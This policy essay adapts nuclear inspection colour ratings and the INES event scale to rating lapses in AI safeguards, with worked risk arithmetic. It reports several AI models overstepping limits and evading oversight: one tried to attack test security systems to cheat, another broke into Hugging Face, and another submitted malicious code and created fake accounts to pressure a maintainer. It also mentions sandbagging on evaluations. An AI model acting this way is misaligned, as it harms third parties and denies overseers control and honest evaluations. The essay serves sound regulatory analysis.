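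A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training, since in one task it recalled a different flaw and used that instead. Company experts therefore also tested Astra on real software in a laboratory, without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours it broke through the defenses of a browser that turned out to lack some of its usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

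An outside security company, Irregular, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two teams used different targets, so these results don't contradict OpenAI's, but they show how much the tier depends on how "many" and "well-protected" are defined.

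### An illustrative matrix

The table below is an invented example that combines the model's tier with the degree of safeguard loss. Its colors show only the order of seriousness and are not tied to the NRC's frequencies. The table assumes four independent layers of safeguards of roughly equal strength and a lapse of about a month.

| Model's tier for the danger in question | One layer weakened | One layer lost | Two layers lost | Three or more lost |
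|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lower threshold | Green | Green | Green | White |
| Lower threshold reached | Green | White | Yellow | Red |
| Upper threshold reached | White | Yellow | Red | Red |

In the filter example, a developer loses one of four layers for 40 days. If the model is below the lower threshold for biological weapons and the developer runs the filter only as a precaution, the finding is green and the developer just has to fix the filter. If the model has reached the lower threshold, the same outage is rated white.

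The incremental risk is 9.9×10⁻⁵ in both cases. The tier changes only the assumed value of the model's help. Help from a model below the threshold might save an amateur time looking up published information, while help from a model above it might get the amateur past a step where most would have failed.

The matrix's colors also imply unstated ratios of harm between tiers. Losing one layer on an upper-tier model gets the same color as losing two on a lower-tier model. If each layer misses one attempt in ten, the shared color implies that a successful attempt with the upper-tier model is about ten times as harmful. The top two rows are offset by two columns, which implies a ratio of about a hundred. Nobody has measured either ratio, so anyone who adopts such a matrix should state and defend both.

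### Why use tiers at all

An inspector could use this method immediately. OpenAI published Astra's cyber tier with the model, so looking it up takes minutes, whereas a panel estimating the damage from a biological attack would need weeks and would probably disagree widely.

Tiers can also help an inspector decide how well a safeguard should have worked. No license document specifies this for AI. Stelling and colleagues say a framework should pair each capability threshold with a required level of protection. If a developer has done this, the inspector can use the tier to identify which safeguards should have been working and to judge how much their loss might matter.

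The pairing is often imprecise. Stelling and colleagues found that developers' thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Even so, the inspector would hold the developer to its own published standard, which is easier to defend than one the inspector made up.

### A capability is not a risk

Jackson and colleagues object to treating capability as a measure of danger. They call capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves", because harm also requires someone who wants to cause it and a vulnerable target. A model that can break into hospital computers poses less risk if hospitals have fixed the flaws it would use. Ziosi and colleagues add that, without a link to concrete harms, it is hard to show that a safeguard is proportionate.

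OpenAI's tests suggest that a model in a lower capability tier can be more likely to act without permission than one in a higher tier. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking exercises and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, in the High tier, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests without production safeguards, while Astra, in the higher Critical tier, never did.

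Astra also refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. If a filter failed on both models, refusal training would let through 41% of these requests on Sol and 8.5% on Astra, about a fifth as many. With the matrix's tenfold ratio for harm, the failure would still be worse on Astra, but only about twice as bad. These figures probably overstate Astra's resistance, because OpenAI designed at least some of the jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models.

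The best reply is that the matrix can work even if capability doesn't equal risk. The tier stands only for consequences. The other axis covers the strength of the remaining layers, and an inspector can give Astra more credit for its refusals there. Much of what the tier leaves out is also the same on both sides of a comparison. If two developers each lose a biology filter in the same month, the number of would-be attackers and the stock of vaccines are the same in both cases.

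Capability tier works less well as a stand-in for consequences when the models have different users. Suppose a lower-tier model is open to everyone and attracts 100 serious attempts a year, while an upper-tier model is available only to vetted testers and attracts one. Both lose a filter for 40 days. The first outage adds 100 times as many expected successes, so even if each success does a tenth of the harm, that outage is ten times as bad overall. Yet the matrix rates the second one color worse. Such a gap in access is plausible, since OpenAI initially restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. An inspector should adjust for large differences in access, perhaps by one color for each factor of ten in the number of attempts.

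The objection is much stronger against using tiers to compare different dangers. The frameworks don't show that a Critical cyber model and a Critical biology model could do equal harm. The matrix can rank biology findings against each other, but it doesn't show whether a white biology finding is as bad as a white cyber one.

### Developers' own tests and definitions

If findings get worse colors when a model moves up a tier, its developer has a reason to keep the model in a lower one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may try to game any classification scheme in this way. The tier definitions can also change. Anthropic's upper weapons threshold used to cover models that could assist expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Since May 2026, it has covered only models that can stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic (2026) says the revision more closely tracks the danger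 it is concerned about, and it may well be right. But if a model met the old wording and not the new one, the same missing filter would have gone from yellow to white when the wording changed.

Developers also disagree on how large a harm they are guarding against. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The dollar thresholds differ by a factor of over 100, which is two columns of the matrix.

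Honest tests can also be wrong. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. An inspector who relied on OpenAI's estimate would have made the same mistake and rated the lack of monitoring too leniently. Future models may make this problem worse by deliberately underperforming on tests. Astra could do so without being noticed when OpenAI instructed it to.

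The people who do the testing can also change. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company disputes this.

None of this rules out tiers, but it is a good reason not to let the developer make the final decision. A regulator could write its own short definitions for the rows, fix them for a year at a time, and have outside testers assign each model to a row. Irregular's work on Astra shows that such testing is feasible, although OpenAI chose the tester. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, has had the power to approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports. Until a regulator has its own definitions, an inspector could at least use the developer's definitions that were in force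 when the lapse began, and change the tier if later tests show that the model was more capable than the developer thought.

### When a developer cannot rule a tier out

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it began applying stricter controls. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the evidence at that point as preliminary. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra met the Critical threshold until 1 September. An inspector who used the Critical tier to rate a lapse during those 25 days would have been assuming the worse of two possibilities.

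Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research. But it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like, so it published a report on sabotage risk. Two models could therefore end up in different rows even if their developers were equally unsure about them.

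An inspector can deal with this by recording both the tier whose safeguards the developer had to apply and the tier that the evidence best supports. The first determines whether there was a failing. Which one should determine the color depends on the general choice between cautious and best-estimate ratings, but the record should at least show that the two tiers differed.

### When every model reaches the top

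OpenAI released its first model rated High for cyberattacks in February 2026 and its first rated Critical, its highest tier, in September. If its competitors' models reach a similar level, every cyber finding at a leading developer will fall in the bottom row, and the tier will no longer help to rank them.

OpenAI had already removed the two lowest levels of its first framework, Low and Medium, and kept High and Critical. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that the two removed levels may have had little practical effect, but argues that they helped people think about how models differed. Tests can also become too easy while the tier they measure is still in use. OpenAI retired two of its tests for High cyber capability because recent models did too well on them.

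Even if all the leading models are in the top tier, the matrix can still separate minor findings from serious ones, because its bottom row runs from white to red. Every US reactor can suffer core damage, so in a sense they are all in one tier too, and the NRC rates findings by how much each raised the likelihood of that damage. If all the leading models could cause a catastrophe, lapses on any of them should count heavily. The single tier becomes a problem if one model in it is far more dangerous than another. A regulator would then need to add a tier. It shouldn't wait for developers to do so, because a new top tier would bring them new obligations, which gives them a reason to delay.

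### One danger at a time

Astra may be Critical for cyberattacks, but it scored far below the marks OpenAI had set as rough indicators of Critical biological capability. On a test of designing DNA sequences, it scored 11%, slightly below Sol, and the mark was 90%. On a test of identifying which protein would bind to a target, it scored zero, and the mark was 30%. OpenAI has since retired both tests because of flaws, but Astra also fell short of the mark on a newer test about how viruses evolve. However, Astra got the highest score so far on one of the biology tests run by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

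An inspector should therefore use the tier for the danger that the failed safeguard was meant to prevent. If Astra's biology filter failed, Astra's cyber tier would be irrelevant. Some safeguards cover several dangers. Anyone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities, so the inspector should use the model's highest tier when rating poor server security.

Mengesha points out that separate tiers miss dangers that cross from one field to another, such as a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory. The inspector could describe such a danger in the finding and ask for a fuller assessment, but the matrix's row for biology would not reflect it.

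### Models used only inside the company

The Hugging Face break-in shows why an unreleased model should not be moved down a row, even though no member of the public can misuse it. OpenAI now treats unauthorized actions by the model itself as a separate route to harm, both during development and after release.

The layers of protection are different when a model is used only inside the company. Account screening matters little when the only users are staff, so the inspector would instead count layers such as isolation from the internet, monitoring of the model's actions, and the ability to stop it quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, similarly sets out different protections for research, internal use and release.

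A model still in training may not have a tier yet. The inspector could provisionally give it the tier of its most capable predecessor, or a higher one if early results suggest it is more capable. OpenAI already uses a similar rule when it requires monitoring during reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for any model at least as capable as Sol. It accepts that this takes about 20% more computing.

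California's law covers internal models, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI wrote to comply with EU and California law includes them only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

### Models whose weights are public

The matrix works worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can delete the filter and train away the refusals, and the developer can't see their logs or close their accounts. All the layers of protection may be gone from the day of release, and nobody can restore them. Read literally, the matrix would rate any open-weight model red once it reached the lower threshold, even if the developer had done nothing wrong.

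A finding requires a failing, so the inspector should look at the decision to publish. If the developer did everything the rules required, there is no finding. If it released the weights without the tests it had promised, or ignored a result that placed the model above the threshold, that is a failing and belongs in the last column. An exposure time would not make sense, because copies will remain in circulation after the developer withdraws the model.

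A developer may publish a model for download and also offer it through its own website with a filter. If that filter fails, the added danger comes mainly from people who lack the skill or hardware to run the downloaded version. Rating the outage by the model's capability tier would therefore exaggerate its significance, since most of the danger came from publishing the model.

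## Severity scales for nuclear events and AI incidents

A capability tier describes the harm a model could do. Several organizations have also built severity scales to rate how bad an event was, whether a radioactive leak or an attack by an AI model. Inspectors, however, usually rate degraded conditions, such as a broken pump or a missing filter, that may never have led to an event. The same underlying fault can receive very different ratings under the two approaches.

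### Events and conditions

When the NRC began issuing colors in 2000, it told inspectors not to use them to rate events. The NRC defined an event's significance as the chance of core damage at that moment, given everything known to be wrong at the plant. A color measures how much a fault added to the frequency of core damage, counting all the accidents that might have happened while the fault lasted.

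Suppose poor maintenance disables one of the two emergency generators in the earlier example for 30 days. With the same figures as before, the outage adds about 7.8×10⁻⁶ to the core damage frequency, which makes it a white finding. If a storm cuts the grid connection during those 30 days, the other generator has a 2% chance of failing to start, and the operators then have a 10% chance of failing to restore power in time. The chance of core damage is therefore 0.02 × 0.1, or 2×10⁻³. This is about 250 times the first figure, although the maintenance was no worse.

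An event assessment also includes failures that no one is to blame for. If the second generator failed by chance during the storm, the chance of core damage would be 10%, but the finding about the first generator would still be white. The main exception is an upset caused by the operator's own poor work, since analysts then calculate the finding's color from the event.

In the filter example, the chance of a successful attempt during the 40-day outage was about one in 10,000. If someone made a serious attempt during the outage and account screening stopped it, that attempt had a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding. A scale that counted only harm would rate the attempt zero.

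### The nuclear event scale

Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. According to the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), each level should be about ten times as severe as the one below.

| Level | Name | What can earn this level | Example |
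|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Actual consequences | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Actual consequences | Kyshtym, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Actual consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Actual consequences | One death from radiation |
| 3 | Serious incident | Smaller consequences, or badly weakened protection | All emergency generators out of action for a month |
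| 2 | Incident | Smaller consequences, or weakened protection | |
| 1 | Anomaly | Weakened protection only | |
| 0 | Below scale | No safety significance | One of four generators fails a test |

Raters consider three criteria, and the highest result becomes the rating. The first is the effect on people and the environment. For large releases, raters use the amount of radioactive material that escaped, converted to an equivalent amount of iodine-131. They don't use the doses people received, because a quick evacuation can keep doses low even after a severe accident.

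The second criterion covers barriers and controls inside major facilities, so a melted core counts as serious even if the containment building holds all the radioactive material. The third criterion is defense in depth, which raters judge mostly by counting the safety layers that remained. An event that weakened protection but had no actual consequences cannot rate above Level 3.

The scale does not cover military activities, harm to patients from medical treatment, or security events such as deliberate attempts to expose people to radiation. Excluding security events would be a serious problem for AI, where much of the feared harm comes from malicious users.

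### Who assigns the level, and why

Each country decides who rates its events. *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (IAEA, 2014) explains that a rater needs technical knowledge, regular practice and public trust, and that all three can be hard to find in one organization. A plant's operator may understand an event best but be the least trusted to rate it. Countries appoint a national officer for the scale, who can make the final decision if others disagree.

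The level is meant to help the public understand an event. Countries generally agree to report events at Level 2 or above through the IAEA, within 24 hours if possible, but they don't have to. The IAEA advises against using the levels to compare plants or to decide on an emergency response. It also recommends, as good practice, that the actions required after an event not depend on its level.

The NRC, by contrast, uses colors to determine its response. The IAEA warns about attaching consequences to INES levels. Some operators have used the levels as performance indicators, which creates pressure to justify lower ratings and leads to long arguments over whether a trivial event is Level 0 or Level 1. An AI regulator that used one scale both to inform the public and to trigger penalties could expect the same arguments.

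### Fukushima and the scale's critics

Japan's regulator gave the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant a provisional Level 4 on 12 March and raised it to Level 5, the same as Three Mile Island, on 18 March. On 12 April, it combined the events at three reactors into one, rated them by their total release, and raised the rating to Level 7. On a scale with tenfold steps, combining three equal events adds only about half a level, so most of the rise from Level 5 to Level 7 probably came from the release figures.

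The IAEA's 2009 manual said a provisional rating should reflect what had happened so far, even if a large release was still possible. Its 2014 guidance, which drew on lessons from Fukushima, instead tells raters to use their best judgment of the final outcome. It warns that revisions in either direction damage trust, and suggests that an early statement such as "no higher than Level 2" can prevent rumors. Such a statement is useful only if someone can justify the upper limit, which would have been difficult at Fukushima.

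Fukushima released roughly a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl, but both are rated Level 7 because INES has no higher level. David Smythe, a British nuclear safety expert, criticized INES for this in 2011. He also argued that it was designed for public relations and that it does not distinguish an accident's magnitude from its effects in a particular place. Seismologists make this distinction by measuring an earthquake's energy separately from the shaking it causes.

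Smythe proposed a formula instead:

magnitude = log₁₀(20 × R)

R is the amount of radioactivity released into the air outside the plant, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 or the equivalent. A release of 500,000 terabecquerels scores 7, and one ten times as large scores 8. The formula has no upper limit, and the score is hard to dispute once the release is known. However, every event that releases no radioactivity outside the plant scores zero, so the formula would be useless for near misses.

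Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette reported in 2015 that INES ratings were highly inconsistent, that many events had no rating, and that the levels did not match the damage accidents had caused. Part of the mismatch is deliberate, because INES does not measure financial damage and rates some events solely because protection was weakened. The inconsistency and missing ratings are harder to justify, because the scale is meant to put events in perspective.

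### How the AI schemes differ

There are competing schemes for rating the severity of AI incidents, but countries have not agreed to use one, as they have with INES for nuclear events. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball et al., 2026) compares many of these schemes and proposes a new one.

| Scheme | What it measures | Who applies it | Do near misses count? |
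|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Harm done, on five levels in each of 13 categories | A language model | No |
| OECD definitions | Harm done, or harm that could plausibly follow | The OECD's news monitor, among others | Yes, as "hazards" |
| EU AI Act | Whether one of four kinds of serious harm occurred | Developers, who report to authorities | No |
| California's SB 53 | Whether one of four kinds of event occurred, most of which require harm | Developers, who report to the state | Only some deception by a model |
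| Gomez and colleagues' flowchart | Whether an incident needs an international response | Whoever is responsible for escalating it | Yes |

Some fields have their own scales. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes four levels, from a brief slowdown in service to a major nationwide outage. These levels are relatively easy to judge, but they would not help with a model that gives advice on weapons.

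### Ratings by a language model

The scale in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* runs from negligible to catastrophic and is based on work by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). An earlier CSET scale in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, also counted harm that "nearly occurred". An incident was "severe" if a few people died or almost died, so the level did not show whether anyone had been hurt. The MIT scale avoids this problem by excluding near misses.

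In *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), a language model first summarizes the reports about an incident and lists the harms. In a separate step, it rates the severity of each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. It also records its reasons, so people can trace mistakes.

Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's. Disagreements were more common for qualitative harms than for countable ones, which is consistent with the view in CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* that data on tangible harm are more consistent. The MIT initiative now reports that the tool's ratings match expert consensus about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other, but has not yet published the study. Its overview, *How is AI harming us?*, still describes systematic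 validation as unfinished.

The tracker's ratings would depend on what people report even if its classifier were perfect. All 1,600 incidents it covers come from voluntary submissions of varying quality. Its "negligible" level includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. Its levels are not comparable across categories, so a severe privacy violation is not necessarily as bad as a severe injury. An inspector could use the tracker to learn what kinds of harm have occurred, but not to set thresholds for findings.

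### Legal categories that wait for harm

The OECD calls an event an AI incident if it led to harm and an AI hazard if it could plausibly have done so. It ranks two categories above an ordinary incident, the "serious AI incident" and the "AI disaster". The OECD put near misses under hazards because experts could not reliably tell them apart from other events that caused no harm. This keeps near misses on record but puts a narrowly averted catastrophe in the same category as a minor software flaw.

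The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents of four kinds:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act does not define how much harm counts as "serious", apart from naming death. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights, within five days. It also asks for some information about near misses, but mostly to supplement other reports.

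California's SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, which developers must report within 15 days. Three require harm: theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

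Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer may know that someone stole its weights but never learn what the thief did with them. If developers had to report only after injuries occurred, the report could come too late to prevent any. Their flowchart therefore calls for immediate escalation, without proof of harm, in three cases: a model has given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, someone has stolen dangerous weights and nobody has confirmed that they are contained, or a developer cannot confirm that it can stop its system.

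Under the flowchart, other near misses result in an "alert", one step below escalation, if the harm would have been severe and the same failure could affect other developers or countries. In one test case, security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They could read about 1.5 million access tokens and control agents that had permission to spend money. They reported the problem and little harm followed, so the incident would rate no higher than the middle level on the MIT scale, but it resulted in an alert under the flowchart.

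### Manipulation and psychological harm

Gomez and colleagues tried their flowchart on ten cases, with five escalated, two given alerts and three discarded. It worked best for sudden events that were serious on their own and in which the AI's role was clear. It worked less well for harm that builds up across many small events.

In January 2026, users of xAI's Grok created sexualized images of people, including children, without their consent, at a rate of up to 6,700 an hour. On the MIT scale, this reached the middle level in several categories but the severe level in none. The scale had no way to combine categories and no adjustment for child victims. The case escalated only because the harm had crossed borders.

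Psychological harm from chatbots had the same problem. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of problems such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but nobody can tell how many would have had them without the chatbot. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the severity test is essentially useless for manipulation and psychological harm. The tracker has since added separate categories for psychological harm and for child sexual exploitation, but it still rates only single incidents.

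One proposal is to group incidents that share a cause and rate the total. Incidents would be grouped if they occurred within about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for similar uses and 90 for similar behavior in different models. EU rules for banks already group related computer failures over six months. Grouping would have caught the Grok images, but it fits chatbot harm less well because that harm is continuous. For chatbot harm, the proposal is to set a baseline rate and report when the rate rises well above it. The NRC treats a degraded condition in a similar way, but no AI regulator has decided what baseline is acceptable.

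### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, October 2026) nevertheless calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

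In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. No known harm followed.

Here is roughly how the schemes would treat the two cases.

| Scheme | Claude Mythos 5 | OpenAI's research model |
|---|---|---|
| MIT scale | Negligible, or minor if the maintainer's trouble counts | Negligible |
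| OECD | Probably a hazard | Probably a hazard |
| EU AI Act | Not a serious incident | Not a serious incident |
| SB 53 | Probably not a critical safety incident | Not one, unless the model deceived OpenAI in a way that raised catastrophic risk |
| Gomez and colleagues' flowchart | Alert, if the code could have done severe damage | Escalate, if OpenAI could not confirm that it could stop the model |

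SB 53's deception category does not seem to fit the first case because the model deceived an outside maintainer, not its developer. The flowchart's result depends on how many people use the software and what the code would have done to them. Gomez and colleagues gave an alert in a similar case, where an AI agent publicly attacked a maintainer who had rejected its code.

The severity of the second case depends mainly on whether OpenAI ever lost the ability to stop the model, even briefly. The length of the pause is not good evidence of severity. The IAEA tells raters to ignore the scale of an emergency response because authorities sometimes take precautions that turn out to be unwarranted, and a cautious AI company could do the same.

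Both cases rank at or near the bottom of the harm scales, alongside a chatbot that gets a train time wrong. These ratings may record the harm accurately, but they are a poor guide to what needs fixing. When the institute replayed its scenario, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. That is a reason to expect more attacks under similar conditions, which harm scales don't take into account.

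### What inspectors can borrow

INES's most useful idea for rating AI findings may be to measure what escaped, regardless of how the response later limited the damage. If a model gives someone working instructions for a dangerous step, the rating should not fall because the police arrested the person the next day. Inspectors could also follow INES in rating an event on several criteria, using the highest rating, and announcing an upper limit while the facts are still coming in.

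Ratings of AI oversight findings should not copy the INES Level 3 cap, which ranks any event without actual consequences below a single death from radiation. The cap makes sense for telling the public what happened, but a month without protection against a catastrophe may deserve a stronger response than an accident that killed one person. The NRC can give a red finding, its most serious, to a plant where nobody was hurt, and an AI inspector needs to be able to do the same.

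The rating of a finding also should not depend on whether an attack happened to occur. An inspector can record an event's severity separately and use the event as evidence about the condition. For example, an attack during a filter outage might show that attempts are more common than assumed, which would raise the estimated risk of every similar outage.

The two records may concern different organizations. The event in July was an attack by Anthropic's model, but the UK AI Security Institute ran the test with an open internet connection. If an inspector judged that connection a failing, the finding would be against the institute, and its exposure time would include every test run the same way, whether or not the model attacked anyone.

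## Choosing between cautious and best-estimate ratings

An inspector who rates a degraded safeguard rarely has a single reliable figure for the risk it added. In the filter example, suppose experts agree only that malicious users would succeed between 1.1×10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² times a year without the filter, against a baseline of 10⁻⁴. The 40-day outage then added between 1.1×10⁻⁶ and 1.1×10⁻³ expected successes. On the NRC's scale, used here only to show the arithmetic, the finding could be anything from white to red, so the inspector has to decide how cautious the rating should be.

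### What the different estimates mean

A best estimate is the figure the evidence best supports, with no margin added for caution. A bounding estimate is a deliberately pessimistic figure that the true value is unlikely to exceed. If the experts' combined view forms a probability distribution, it can be summarized in several other ways. Suppose the distribution is lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), with a median of 9.9×10⁻⁵ and a 5% chance that the true figure is more than ten times the median.

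| Estimate | Meaning | Risk added by the outage | Color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | The true figure is as likely to be higher as lower | 9.9×10⁻⁵ | Yellow |
| Mean | The average of all possible figures, weighted by their probability | 2.6×10⁻⁴ | Red |
| 95th percentile | There is a 5% chance that the true figure is higher | 9.9×10⁻⁴ | Red |
| Bounding estimate | The top of the experts' range | 1.1×10⁻³ | Red |

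For a lognormal distribution, the mean is:

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

Here σ, which measures the spread, equals ln(10)/1.645, or 1.40, because the 95th percentile is ten times the median and lies 1.645 standard deviations above it. The mean is therefore about 2.7 times the median. With this spread, any median above about 3.8×10⁻⁵ would give a red mean, so the median and mean would give different ratings across a large part of the yellow band.

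A "best estimate" can mean either the median or the mean, so an inspector who commits to using a best estimate has not yet determined the color. The distribution gives a 50% chance that the true figure is red, 45% that it is yellow and 5% that it is white.

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) recommends comparing the mean with a threshold. One reason is that the NRC's safety goals are meant to be compared with means. Another is that the mean partly accounts for uncertainty. In typical reactor studies, the mean falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles. In the filter example it is at the 76th, so a rater who uses it is already mildly cautious.

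Putting average values into the formula doesn't always give the mean increment. Suppose the only test data make it equally likely that the three remaining layers each miss 1% of attempts or that they each miss 19%. Using the average, 10%, gives the familiar 9.9×10⁻⁵. But the average of 0.01³ and 0.19³ is 3.4 times as large as 0.1³, so the mean increment is 3.4×10⁻⁴, which is red. This happens even if the layers fail independently, because all three estimates rely on the same uncertain data. Drouin and colleagues warn that reactor analysts underestimate the mean if they overlook this when several pumps or valves share one set of failure data.

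### How the NRC combines caution and realism

NUREG-1855 mainly concerns plant owners' requests to change how they run their reactors, but its account of cautious analysis applies more widely. It distinguishes three grades of caution. A bounding analysis assumes the worst credible outcome and the highest credible frequency, for example that any fire in a room destroys everything there and that the sprinklers never work. A conservative analysis gives a figure between the best estimate and the worst case. A realistic analysis uses best-estimate data, at least for the parts that matter most.

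For the missing filter, a conservative analyst might assume that each remaining layer misses three attempts in ten. A bounding analyst who did not trust those layers at all would assume that they miss everything, and would get 0.9 × 40/365, or about 0.1, which is 90 times the top of the experts' range. Drouin and colleagues call an outcome credible if relevant experts can believe it and it has a sound technical basis, so a bounding estimate depends on judgment too. They chose not to define it as a fixed percentile, because finding the percentile would require the full analysis that a bounding estimate is meant to avoid.

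As in the first step of Appendix M, the NRC uses cautious assumptions mostly to dismiss findings. For anything above green, it wants realistic estimates. According to the NRC's technical basis, analysts' judgments should not be "purposefully biased in a conservative manner" when the truth could lie in either direction. Analysts also may not make one input too high to compensate for another they think is too low. They may set an input to its worst value to show that it doesn't affect the color, if they record that purpose.

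The agency accepts more uncertainty when assigning a color than when making a licensing decision. A color concerns a past failing that the operator has usually corrected, while a license change can affect risk for the rest of the plant's life. Staff can therefore stop refining an analysis when more work is unlikely to change what the agency does next.

How much justification a result needs also depends on how close it is to a threshold. Drouin and colleagues ask for little when a result is far below the limit and much more when it is near or above it. In the filter example, the median is only about 1% below the boundary with red, so a yellow rating based on it would need a lot of justification.

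### "Greater than green"

When NRC staff are fairly sure that a finding is not green but can't decide which color it is, they can give it the preliminary label "greater than green". The NRC's procedure for its review panel lists this label alongside white, yellow and red. The label would suit the filter example, where even the lowest figure in the experts' range is slightly above the green band.

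One case shows how much can depend on a single assumption. The NRC's *Nine Mile Point Nuclear Station, Units 1 and 2* (2013) describes a New York reactor that was shut down for refueling. On 16 April 2013, a contractor opened the wrong electrical cabinet and cut off part of the plant's control power. On the operators' third attempt to restore it, a false alarm signal left over from the power loss stopped the only cooling pump in use. The operators restored cooling about half an hour later, well before the water could boil. The failing was an inadequate procedure for restoring the power.

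To rate it, an NRC analyst estimated the chance that the operators would have failed to restart the cooling and then also failed to add water. They would have had about nine hours before the core was exposed. The analyst's separate figures for these two errors multiply to roughly one in 100 million, but a floor of one in a million determined the color. Agency guidance set that floor for any combination of human errors, on the grounds that such errors are always somewhat connected, even if nobody can say how.

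| Floor for combined human errors | NRC's core damage probability | Plant's own figure | Color |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1×10⁻⁸ | 5.6×10⁻⁸ | Green |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.4×10⁻⁷ | 1.6×10⁻⁷ | Green |
| 5×10⁻⁷ | 5.4×10⁻⁷ | 5.6×10⁻⁷ | Green |
| 10⁻⁶ (used by the NRC) | 1.05×10⁻⁶ | 1.1×10⁻⁶ | White |

The two sides' models agreed closely, so the dispute was almost entirely about the floor. A different NRC guide recommended a floor of 10⁻⁵, which would probably have put the result near the boundary between white and yellow.

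The NRC called its result a best estimate, although the floor looks like deliberate caution. The analyst thought the floor was realistic because the operators had already missed several warnings and had caused the loss of cooling themselves, and judged from experience that the chance of their failing for nine hours was about one in a million. Both readings are reasonable, so an inspector should state a rule like this floor separately and show the result without it.

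The analyst was also unsure what share of core damage accidents in these conditions would cause a large early release, but thought it was between 10% and 90%. With the floor in place, every value in that range gives white on the release measure, so a better estimate would not change the color.

In September, the NRC issued the finding as "greater than green" and asked the operator how staff would have noticed and responded to the problem, whether the floor was appropriate, and how quickly people nearby could have left. A public conference followed on 1 November, and the NRC issued a final rating of green on 10 December.

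A provisional rating can itself harm the reputation of the organization being rated. *Oswego, NY Nuclear Plant to be Cited for Safety Violation*, a press release from the campaign group Alliance for Green Economy, treated the September letter as notice of a coming citation for a "near-miss accident". Anyone who read only the release would have had a worse impression of the plant than the final rating supported. An AI inspector's provisional rating could lead to similar headlines about a developer.

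### The case for caution

Some of the harm that AI safeguards are meant to prevent is irreversible. Overrating a missing filter wastes the developer's time on extra inspections. But if an inspector underrates it, the developer may leave the underlying weakness in place, and the next lapse could help someone cause an epidemic. When underrating is so much worse than overrating, it seems sensible to err towards a red rating.

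This is a good reason to act quickly but a weaker reason to inflate the estimate. The developer should restore the filter whatever color the finding gets. The thresholds for that end state, or the model's capability tier, should account for the severity of an epidemic. An inspector who sets strict thresholds because the harm is severe, and then raises the probability for the same reason, counts the severity twice.

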